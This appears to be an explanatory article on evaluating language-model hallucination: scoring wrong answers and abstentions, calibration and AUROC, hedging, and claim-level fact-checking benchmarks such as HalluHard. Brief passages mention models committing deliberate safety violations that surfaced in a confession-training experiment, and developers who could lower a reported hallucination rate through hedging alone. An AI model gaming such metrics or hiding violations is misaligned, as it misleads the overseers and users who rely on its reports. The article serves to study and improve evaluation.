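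A model that declines every question is useless, yet it scores zero when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones. When Jackson and colleagues launched AA-Omniscience, a net score of zero would have ranked 4th among 36 models. They reply that real models don't behave this way. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%. The ranking itself can also be defended if the penalty for errors is about right for the use in question, because a model with more wrong answers than right ones then does more harm than silence. The score alone cannot distinguish a silent model from one that is right and wrong equally often, but publishing accuracy next to it solves that problem.

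The same fault is worse in the hallucination rate, because a model that declines every question gets a perfect 0%. Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate on the original question set, at 1%. On the revised set, the similarly small LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, at 8%. A low rate may mean only that a model declines nearly every question it can't answer, no matter how many of those there are.

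Artificial Analysis has partly allowed for this in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10%, and 100% minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would score 5 of those 15 points, the same as a model that got half the questions right and half wrong.

The right penalty for a wrong answer is also hard to set, because how much an error matters depends on the use. OpenAI's published guidance for its models only ranks a correct answer above declining and declining above a wrong answer, which is compatible with any positive penalty. Kalai and colleagues call the 50% threshold behind the net score "not uniformly appropriate" and propose stating the penalty and testing several. This seems right for a general benchmark, as it shows whether a model can adjust to different stakes. A company testing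 an assistant for one purpose needs this less, because it can estimate how much errors matter for that purpose.

However, people almost never tell an assistant how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use in this respect. A model could do very well when the question includes the penalty for a wrong answer and still guess freely when a customer just asks about a refund. The airline would have to put its preferred confidence threshold in the assistant's standing instructions and run the test with them in place.

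The grades are also crude. A grader has to force "I would guess 1987", which is neither a plain answer nor a refusal, into one category. All errors carry the same penalty, although overstating a lift's capacity is more dangerous than understating it. A partly right answer adds nothing to the net score, just like a declined one, but it lowers the hallucination rate by enlarging the denominator. If the correct figure is 24.8, a model that answers "25" gets no credit in the net score for being close, but its hallucination rate is lower than if it had answered 28.0.

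Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that the scoring of declined answers will still matter as models gain better knowledge and web search, though some people expect otherwise. Accuracy will never reach 100%, they argue, because some questions have no discoverable answer, and right-or-wrong marking favours a guess whenever a search fails. They also describe a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinates. This refutes the strict claim that hallucination is inevitable, but such a program would be of little use to most people. How much useful knowledge a model must withhold to avoid errors is an empirical question.

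### Current results on AA-Omniscience

In the revised test, AA-Omniscience v1.1, a model is asked each question once and has no access to search. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model answered 12% of questions wrongly. The other 9% were partly right or declined. The hallucination rate is the proportion of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, which is 12 / 21, or about 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

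Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%, at its medium setting, which limits how much it reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 58% accuracy at the high setting, but the hallucination rate at that setting is 11%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes the medium setting's rate as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, so accuracy at that setting is at least 45%. If it is between 45% and 58%, Carbon answers about 2% of the questions incorrectly at the medium setting.

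The table gives the missing shares for four models, calculated from the published scores, so its entries may be off by a point or so. The last column is an upper estimate because it assumes that no answers were partly right.

| Model and setting | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% | 13% |
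| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 54 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65% | 17% | 48 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 46 | 4% | 4% |

Opus 5.5 and Carbon are a real example of the contrast between models A and B. Opus 5.5 gets more questions right, but Carbon is the better choice once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.6 of the credit for a right one. Fable 5.2 has a much larger lead over Carbon in knowledge, and Carbon overtakes it only when the penalty is roughly three times the credit. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score −29 and Carbon about 16. The questions behind these figures did not mention such a penalty, and Fable 5.2 might decline more often if they did.

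Even within Artificial Analysis' own pages, the gap between two models depends on the formula. Fable 5.2 is 13 points ahead of Carbon on net score, but each earns about 10 of the 15 points under the Intelligence Index's weights. Small gaps in net score deserve less attention, because a different draw of 3,000 similar questions could easily move the score of a model with Fable 5.2's results by 2 points in either direction.

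### Reading a hallucination rate

The 57% and 4% rates leave out every question that the model got right, so neither is the chance that a given answer is false. When Fable 5.2 failed to produce a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one 57% of the time and otherwise declined or was partly right. Someone reading an answer needs to know what share of the answers the model gives are wrong. For Fable 5.2, that share is 12% or 13%, and it applies only to questions as hard as those in the test.

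Journalists often miss this. Voss writes that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The mistake matters little for Carbon, since probably between 3% and 5% of the answers it gives at that setting are wrong, but the same reading of Fable 5.2's rate would overstate its errors more than fourfold. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. These add up to 142%, so they cannot be shares of the same total. The 88% is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, which means it was wrong on about 40% of all questions.

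Researchers also use "hallucination rate" for other ratios. In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues use it for wrong answers divided by all questions. By that definition, model A's rate is 35% instead of 87.5%, and model B's is 6% instead of 10%. Readers therefore can't interpret a published rate without knowing its denominator.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 300 of the questions it used to decline. It now gets 700 right, declines 240, and still gets 60 wrong. Its hallucination rate doubles from 10% to 20% because the denominator includes fewer declined questions. The rate is a reasonable measure of how a model behaves when it lacks an answer, but a poor basis for deciding which model will mislead people less often.

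### How scores have changed since late 2025

At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it got about 49% of all questions wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but it still got more questions wrong (about 22%) than right (16%).

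The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported soon afterwards that Google's new model had reached a net score of 13, mostly through greater accuracy. By spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, but it scored 20 because it answered 37% of the questions wrongly.

| Period | Questions | Best net score | Highest accuracy |
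|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, launch | Original | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) |
| Late 2025 | Original | 13 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 54% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Spring 2026 | Original | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
| Later in 2026 | Original | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Latest results | Revised in October 2026 | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

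The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, but most models scored lower on the revised questions, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain the rise. Much of the rise came from greater knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader at launch, got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong, with a hallucination rate of 48%. Fable 5.2 gets only 12% wrong, but its hallucination rate is probably higher. It answers far more questions correctly, but when it doesn't, it still gives a wrong answer about as often as it declines.

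## Testing whether a model's confidence tells users when to believe it

Penalising wrong answers encourages a model to decline when its confidence is low, but that helps only if its confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. If this were true of an airline's assistant, the airline could show customers the confident answers and pass the other questions to staff. To test how well this would work, an evaluator needs a confidence score for each of the model's answers.

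### Getting a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage with each answer. If it gives none, a person or another model can judge how sure the wording sounds. For example, "it was 1961" sounds surer than "I think it may have been 1961". An evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities (a token is a word or word fragment) can average them over the answer. Entropy, a related measure, is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. An evaluator can also ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree.

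These methods can give different results. If a model is equally likely to write "1961" and "August 4, 1961", each answer gets a modest probability even though both are correct. Asking repeatedly avoids this problem if the grader treats the two as the same answer, but it takes several times as much computation. In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) call agreement between answers "consistency", because measuring it takes at least two answers, and reserve "confidence" for a property of a single answer.

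All of these figures come from the model itself, so a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time with high token probabilities and no hedging.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. To test this, an evaluator groups the answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that are correct. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

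Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination at all. Suppose two invented models each answer ten questions and get six right:

| Model and stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model C, 60% on all ten answers | 6 | 4 |
| Model D, 80% on five answers | 4 | 1 |
| Model D, 40% on the other five | 2 | 3 |

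Both models are perfectly calibrated. From model C's confidence figure, a user can learn how often the model is right overall, but not which answers to believe. A user who accepts only the answers model D gives with 80% confidence sees one wrong answer instead of four, but also loses two of the six right ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Model C has only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model D has six right and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the other 10 are ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

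AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures. If model D's figures were 99% and 95% instead of 80% and 40%, its AUROC would still be 0.71, but a customer who took them literally would trust nearly every answer. A developer with a set of graded answers can correct this by replacing each figure with the share of answers given that figure that were correct. Model C can't be fixed this way, because its confidence figure is the same for every answer.

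### What weak discrimination costs

Yona, Geva and Matias argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) that models without search have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack. They conjecture that this ability to recognise gaps is inherently difficult to improve. If so, a developer can remove most of the remaining errors only by making the model also withhold many correct answers.

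Their main evidence is that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They cite an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, a best result of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. They also plot results on SimpleQA Verified, where most leading models answered nearly every question and made many errors, while the more cautious ones declined to answer many. None combined high accuracy with few errors.

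Yona and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many correct answers are lost when a model withholds answers using confidence scores that only weakly separate right from wrong. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, 25% of them wrong, and drew the confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions chosen to resemble published results. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining loss would come from weak discrimination. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss would still be about 28%, and it would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher.

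The 5% is a share of all questions, including declined ones. Out of 1,000 questions, the simulated model starts with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones, and ends with about 360 right, 50 wrong and 590 declined. So about 12% of the answers users receive are still wrong. Reducing that share to 5% with the same two distributions would mean discarding about 97% of the correct answers, although a result this extreme depends heavily on the exact shape of the distributions.

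Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of correct answers kept against errors remaining. Two models with the same AUROC can differ a great deal where few errors are allowed, which is the part of the curve that matters most to a hospital or an airline. The curve also shows whether a technique for reducing hallucinations has made the model's confidence better at separating correct answers from errors or just made the model decline more often.

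### Newer models

The simulation shows what follows from an AUROC of 0.71, but the published values come largely from older models. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues, in which a model declined whenever two of its own answers to a SimpleQA question disagreed, allows a rough check on four later ones. The last column is calculated from the simulation's two distributions:

| Model | Wrong answers removed | Right answers lost | Loss in the simulation for the same cut |
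|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 14% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 14% | 38% |
| Grok 4 | 68% | 27% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 8% | 9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 lost a much smaller share of their correct answers than the simulated model did, so agreement between their answers must separate right from wrong better than an AUROC of 0.71 would suggest. The trade-off remains, since every model lost some correct answers, but a 52% loss looks too pessimistic as a general figure.

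A very low hallucination rate does not by itself show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On the revised AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Argon got 48% of the questions right and 2% wrong. If none of its answers were partly right, it declined the other 50%, and how well it discriminates depends on how many of those it would have got right. If it would have got 10% of them right, it withheld only 9% of all its correct answers, and its decision to answer or decline, treated as a confidence score with two levels, has an AUROC of about 0.93. If it would have got half of them right, it withheld 34% and the AUROC is about 0.79, well inside the old range.

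The published scores don't include this number, so a low hallucination rate alone can't settle the question. An evaluator could measure it by running the test again and requiring an answer to every question. Claude Fable 5.2's results fit the conjecture better, since its high score comes more from knowledge than from declining to answer.

### Signals inside the model

Some researchers think that a model's internal state distinguishes true statements from false ones, and that better ways of reading that state will shrink the trade-off. Yona and colleagues consider this worth pursuing but doubt that such a signal exists for every obscure fact. They point out that detectors trained on internal states often fail on new kinds of questions, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite an experiment in which models trained to confess misconduct learned to admit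 deliberate safety violations but not hallucinations, perhaps because nothing inside the models marked the hallucinations as errors.

Ermilova and colleagues tried to extract more information from the internal state by scoring each token separately. A large "expert" model answered medical multiple-choice questions and gave its reasoning, and a small "student" model answered the same questions. The team trained a statistical program to estimate, from the student's internal state, how likely each of the student's tokens was to match the expert's. Once trained, the program needs only the student and a single answer. The team combined these trust scores with ordinary token probabilities and entropies into 15 figures per answer, then trained a classifier to predict from them whether the answer was right.

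The classifier's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that it identifies. Guessing gives 50%. On medical questions, the 15 figures together reached between 66% and 84% for four small models, while the best conventional measure used alone reached between 60% and 82%. Using 15 figures instead of one should give some advantage anyway, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much the new token scores add.

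Mathematics problems were a harder test. When the team trained the classifier on one batch of problems and tested it on another, balanced accuracy was 52% or 50%, depending on how they had labelled the solutions. The team attributes this to a mismatch between the batches. Under one labelling method, 29% of solutions were right in the first batch and 72% in the second. The explanation is plausible, but an assistant's users also change what they ask, and a detector that fails when their questions change is of limited use. Another weakness is that the method counts a token as correct only if the expert has the same token in the same position, so a student can be right in different words and still score badly.

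### Counting only confident errors

Yona and colleagues propose that models give uncertain answers with a suitable warning. They define a hallucination as a confident error, meaning incorrect information given without suitable qualification. An error with a suitable hedge is a hypothesis that the user can check. Suppose a model is well calibrated and has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. It can state all 100 without a warning and mislead people 40 times, or decline all 100 and withhold 60 correct answers. If it gives them with a clear warning, users get the 60 correct answers and know that they need to check. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a guess.

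Hedging everything would be as uninformative as saying 60% every time, so they want hedges to match the model's own uncertainty, which they call faithful uncertainty. (This is a different sense of "faithful" from support in a source document.) Their test has three steps:

1. Ask the question repeatedly. The model's confidence in a claim is the share of the repeated answers that don't contradict it.
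2. Have another model estimate, from the wording alone, how likely a reader would be to think the claim true. This is the claim's decisiveness.
3. Subtract the average gap between the two from 1.

Suppose a model writes "the museum opened in 1904", but only four of ten repeated answers are compatible with that date. Its confidence is 0.4. If the wording has a decisiveness of 0.95, the gap between the two is 0.55 and the score is 0.45. "It may have been 1904, but I'm not sure" might have a decisiveness of 0.45, which would raise the score to 0.95. Neither score shows whether the date is right, because the test never compares it with a reference answer.

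A model that is nearly always consistent could score well without ever hedging, so the final measure gives equal weight to each level of confidence. A score of 0.5 means the model's wording is unrelated to its confidence. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

One objection to the proposal is that it would divert effort from making models more accurate. Yona and colleagues answer that the two goals are complementary, and that developers already have strong reasons to increase a model's knowledge. Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. The reply is that the proposal covers factual claims, not creative writing, and that a model can flag one doubtful date or line of code without qualifying the whole answer. Testing the model alone can't show whether people act on such a flag.

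Yona and colleagues argue that a model's confidence still matters when it can search, because it has to determine when to look something up and whether to rely on a web page that conflicts with what it learned in training. They cite studies in which search agents ran many unnecessary searches.

A more serious problem is that the new definition lowers the number of hallucinations without making any answer more accurate. A developer could reduce its published hallucination rate just by adding hedges. The faithfulness test would detect indiscriminate hedging, but it can't detect a model that is consistently and confidently wrong, because the model's wording matches its confidence. Yona and colleagues accept this and say that only more knowledge will correct such "honest mistakes". An evaluator who adopts their definition should therefore report the total number of wrong answers as well as the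 number given confidently.

### Declining questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered without more information, such as "How much is the fare?" when the customer hasn't named a route and a date. AbstentionBench uses material from 20 datasets to test whether models decline unanswerable or underspecified questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page lists 23 models, identified only by codes, with average scores from 0.49 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores draw on precision (the share of a model's abstentions that were justified), recall (the share of unanswerable questions it declined) and F1, which combines them, so a score of 0.81 doesn't mean that a model declined 81% of the questions it should have.

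A model may be good at spotting a faulty question but poor at recognising that it lacks a fact. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) examined this in *HALLUHARD* with 350 short questions. In each of two subjects, art and research, they used the same templates to ask 50 questions about invented artworks or papers and 50 about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other 150 questions, on geography, history and science, concerned facts that were either invented or extremely obscure.

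In both art and research, models were more likely to decline questions about invented items than about obscure real ones, which they more often answered falsely. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training data, whereas an obscure real one has left just enough for a guess to have some chance of success. They did not test this explanation directly. Even so, tests made up only of invented items, including the kind that Bang and colleagues use, probably make a model look more cautious than it will be with real but little-known facts. An airline that tested its assistant only on routes that don't exist could miss false answers about a real fare rule that few customers ask about.

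Reasoning before answering can make a model decline questions more or less often, depending on the model. Both Yona and colleagues and Fan and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, in which Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning makes models decline less often. But Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with reasoning, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline less often.

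### Asking the same question again

A customer usually asks once, but an assistant may answer the same question thousands of times, so an evaluator also needs to know how often it fails when asked repeatedly. This is tested separately from accuracy and calibration. Kelly (2026) announced Google DeepMind's version, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. The technical report, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), describes 544 easy questions in 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

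Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times, then calculated the chance that four answers picked at random from the six would all be correct. If a model is right five times out of six, that chance is one in three, because 10 of the 15 possible sets of four include the wrong answer. For each family of four questions, they multiplied the four chances to get the chance that all 16 answers would be correct.

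| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the best of the 18 models. When one success in the 16 tries was enough, the top 12 models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the ability, and mostly fail because they use it inconsistently. That conclusion is too strong for Astra. A model can succeed once in 16 tries while failing three of the four questions every time, and giving Astra four tries at each question instead of one raised its score by only 0.1 points. If its failures had been random, with a 2.2% chance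 on each try, it would have answered about 70% of families without an error. It answered 92.4% without an error because its failures were concentrated on a few questions.

Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect family score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Agreement between repeated answers is therefore a limited measure of confidence. It can expose an occasional failure, but a model that gives the same wrong answer six times scores as fully confident. The data don't show how often that happened, since six wrong answers can also differ from one another.

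Small changes in a question can also determine whether a model fails. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. An airline should therefore ask its assistant each test question several times and in several wordings, because a single pass could easily miss a failure.

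The percentages don't carry over to ordinary use. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a small panel of models had failed, although 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the questions were finished. More than half of the questions include an image, and misreading images accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. There is also no human score for 16 tries. Four people attempted each original question once, and they were right 91% of the time on the questions that stayed in the test.

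Kelly and colleagues also had a checker model read one wrong answer for each question that a model failed, to see whether the answer was hedged. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of these answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second checker model found less hedging overall but the same order. These figures may mean that Anthropic's models are better at warning users of a mistake, or only that they hedge more in general. The study can't show which, because the researchers did not also count hedges in correct answers.

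## Checking long answers claim by claim

A short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, but a long one may contain thirty true statements and two false ones. A single mark would leave out most of what a user needs to know, so evaluators split long answers into separate claims and check each one against evidence. The claim error rate is the share of checked claims found to be false or unsupported.

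### A worked example

Suppose an airline refunds its cheapest tickets, called Saver tickets, only if a close relative of the passenger has died. It refunds the full fare if it receives the death certificate within 90 days of the flight. Its written rules don't cover how soon it pays. A customer asks about a refund after a death in the family, and the airline's assistant replies: "I'm sorry for your loss. Saver tickets are normally non-refundable, but we make an exception when a close relative dies. Send us the death certificate within 30 days of the flight and you'll get the full fare back. The money usually arrives within a week."

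An evaluator would check this reply in five steps.

1. Split the reply into claims, and reword each one so that a grader can judge it without seeing the rest. "The money usually arrives within a week" becomes "The airline usually pays refunds on Saver tickets within a week".
2. Drop anything that can't be true or false, such as the condolence.
3. Find evidence for each claim. Here the evidence is the fare rules, but for a question about history it might be an encyclopedia or the results of a web search.
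4. Judge whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. Divide the number of failed claims by the number checked.

The reply contains six claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Saver tickets are normally non-refundable. | Supported |
| The airline makes an exception when a close relative dies. | Supported |
| The refund in that case is the full fare. | Supported |
| The customer has to send the death certificate. | Supported |
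| The certificate has to arrive within 30 days of the flight. | Contradicted: the limit is 90 days |
| The airline usually pays these refunds within a week. | Not in the rules |

Two of the six claims fail, so the claim error rate is 33%. The wrong deadline contradicts the rules, but the claim about payment within a week may well be true. When the evidence comes from a web search, a claim can lack support just because it is obscure, so contradicted claims are worth counting separately from those without evidence. Like the scores for short answers, the rate counts both failures equally, although a customer could lose the refund because of the wrong deadline, while a slightly late payment would do little harm.

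### How the split changes the score

There is no single correct way to divide the reply. A finer split would turn the claim about the exception into three: that there is an exception, that it covers deaths, and that the person who died must be a close relative. A coarser split would treat each sentence as one claim.

| Unit checked | Number of units | Units that fail | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
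| Very small claims | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Claims as in the first table | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Sentences, without the condolence | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| The whole reply | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All four rates describe the same reply with the same two mistakes, so two published claim error rates are comparable only if the evaluators split the answers into claims in the same way.

Splitting an answer very finely also creates mistakes. If the splitter leaves out the condition about a death, the claim becomes "The airline refunds the full fare on Saver tickets", which is false as a general statement, and the grader will fail a claim that the assistant never made. Splitting can also hide an error. Suppose the assistant had written that the airline introduced the exception because of a court ruling. If the ruling was real but had nothing to do with the exception, separate claims about the ruling and the exception would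 both pass, and the grader would miss the false connection between them.

### Why the error rate favours short answers

An answer's precision is the share of its claims that are correct, or 100% minus the claim error rate. A model can get perfect precision by making one safe claim, just as it can get perfect attempted accuracy on short questions by answering only the one it is sure of. If the assistant had replied only that Saver tickets are normally non-refundable, its precision would have been 100%, but the customer would have missed out on a refund.

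The usual remedy is to measure recall as well. Recall is the share of the points a good answer should contain that the answer gets right. The refund question has four such points: the exception, the full fare, the certificate and the 90-day limit. The longer reply gets three of them right, for a recall of 75%, and the one-sentence reply gets none. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a method for testing AI systems inside companies, calls this measure key-element capture. It takes the list of points from a document that an expert prepared for the same task. It also counts irrelevant sentences, because otherwise a system could capture every point by writing about everything.

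Nobody can list everything that belongs in a good answer to a broad question such as "What is known about Saturn's rings?" The designers of LongFact, a 2024 set of questions that call for long answers, instead picked a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain. If an answer has S supported claims, then:

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

Suppose one answer makes 5 claims, all supported, and another makes 15, of which 12 are supported. If K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, is 10, the short answer has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, which combine into an F1 of 0.67. The long answer scores higher, with a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.89. If K is 5, the short answer's F1 rises to 1 and it scores higher instead. Choosing K means deciding how much detail users want, so an evaluator should publish it.

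Fan and colleagues don't measure recall in HalluHard, whose main part tests long answers. They check five randomly chosen claims from each answer, and argue that this makes models comparable even if some write more than others. Sampling keeps an answer with 40 claims from counting eight times as much as one with 5, but a model can still score better by saying less. If a cautious model makes 5 claims, all correct, and a thorough one makes 40, of which 4 are wrong, a random sample will on average show 0% errors for the cautious model and 10% for the thorough one. Evaluators still need a measure of recall to tell whether answers are complete.

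### From Wikipedia facts to web searches

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, made claim-by-claim checking popular. They split model-written biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia. Checking against Wikipedia works only for people and subjects that it covers well.

Released with LongFact in 2024, SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) replaced Wikipedia with web search. As Fan and colleagues describe it, a model first extracts claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a search query and uses the results to write the next one. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. Because the search service returns only snippets, the few lines that appear under each link, SAFE may fail a true claim if the evidence is in a table, a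 footnote or the middle of a long report. It may also pass a false claim if an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it.

The leading models soon did very well on these tests. OpenAI reported error rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five of its 2025 models on LongFact and FActScore, with web browsing switched on. According to Fan and colleagues, the GPT-5 models reached about 1% on LongFact even without browsing. LongFact mostly covers subjects that are well documented on the web, so these low rates don't show how a model will do on a specialist's question.

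### How HalluHard works

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI tools for lawyers, and 50 are modelled on California bar exams. One asks whether a witness may testify that, the night before an alleged assault, the accused talked about visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from published guidelines and the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. Half of those papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and the other half had more than 1,000. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

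Each conversation has three turns. After the first and second answers, another model plays the user, reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. The citations give the grader something definite to check, but a model without web search has to cite from memory, which few users would ask it to do.

For law, research and medicine, the grading is automatic. A model picks out claims that have a citation, skipping statements of doubt and sources that the answer only lists. False statements without a citation are therefore not counted. For each selected claim, a second model searches the web for up to five rounds, stopping once it rates the evidence as sufficient. Unlike SAFE, the program downloads whole web pages and PDF files. It then gives the grader the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about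 1,500 words. The grader can still miss evidence in a long paper if the program selects the wrong passages, but if it can't reach a verdict, the claim goes to a model that can run its own searches.

The grader first checks whether the source exists and matches the citation, then whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* gives an example in which a model describes SimpleQA as covering "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". The model cites the right paper with the right details, but SimpleQA avoids time-sensitive questions, so the claim fails the second check.

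The rest of that claim is true, since SimpleQA's questions are difficult and cover many topics. A FActScore-style split would therefore probably have produced two supported claims and one false one. Under HalluHard's instructions for legal claims, which resemble those for research and medicine, a claim fails if any part of it lacks support. A citation also fails if any detail is wrong, such as the year or the page number. These strict rules partly explain why HalluHard's error rates are higher than the 1% on LongFact.

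Coding answers seldom cite anything, and a function that looks invented may be defined earlier in the same answer. The grader therefore reads the whole response and fails it if any software it installs or imports, or any function it calls, doesn't exist. A typical mistake is to call "read_jsonl", a function that doesn't exist in pandas, a popular library for the programming language Python.

Careful checking by hand is slow. Two postgraduates spent around ten hours checking 10 research answers, which contained just over 120 claims. Fan and colleagues used a model as the grader but still limited the cost by using only 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of law, research and medicine. At five claims per answer, this gives up to 1,500 claims per model in each subject. In coding they used all 200 questions, which gave 600 responses.

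### What HalluHard found

The table shows seven of the 17 configurations tested. The figures are shares of claims for law, research and medicine, but shares of whole responses for coding. The average therefore mixes two units and is useful only as a rough ranking.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
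| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

HalluHard's website gives a hallucination rate of about 30% for the two best configurations together. That fits Opus 4.5 with search, but the rate for GPT-5.2-thinking with search is 38.2%. The ranking also depends on the subject. In coding, GPT-5.2-thinking made far fewer mistakes than Opus 4.5 when both could search. Fan and colleagues have no results with search for the open-weight models, or for Gemini, because their grader could not open the links that Google's search tool returned.

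Search helped a lot in research and medicine, but not everywhere. With search, Opus 4.5's error rate in coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Both increases could be chance, because with 1,500 claims, an error rate near one third is uncertain by at least 2 or 3 points either way, and by more if mistakes cluster in particular conversations. Search therefore brought no clear benefit in these two cases, but the increases are too small to conclude that it did harm.

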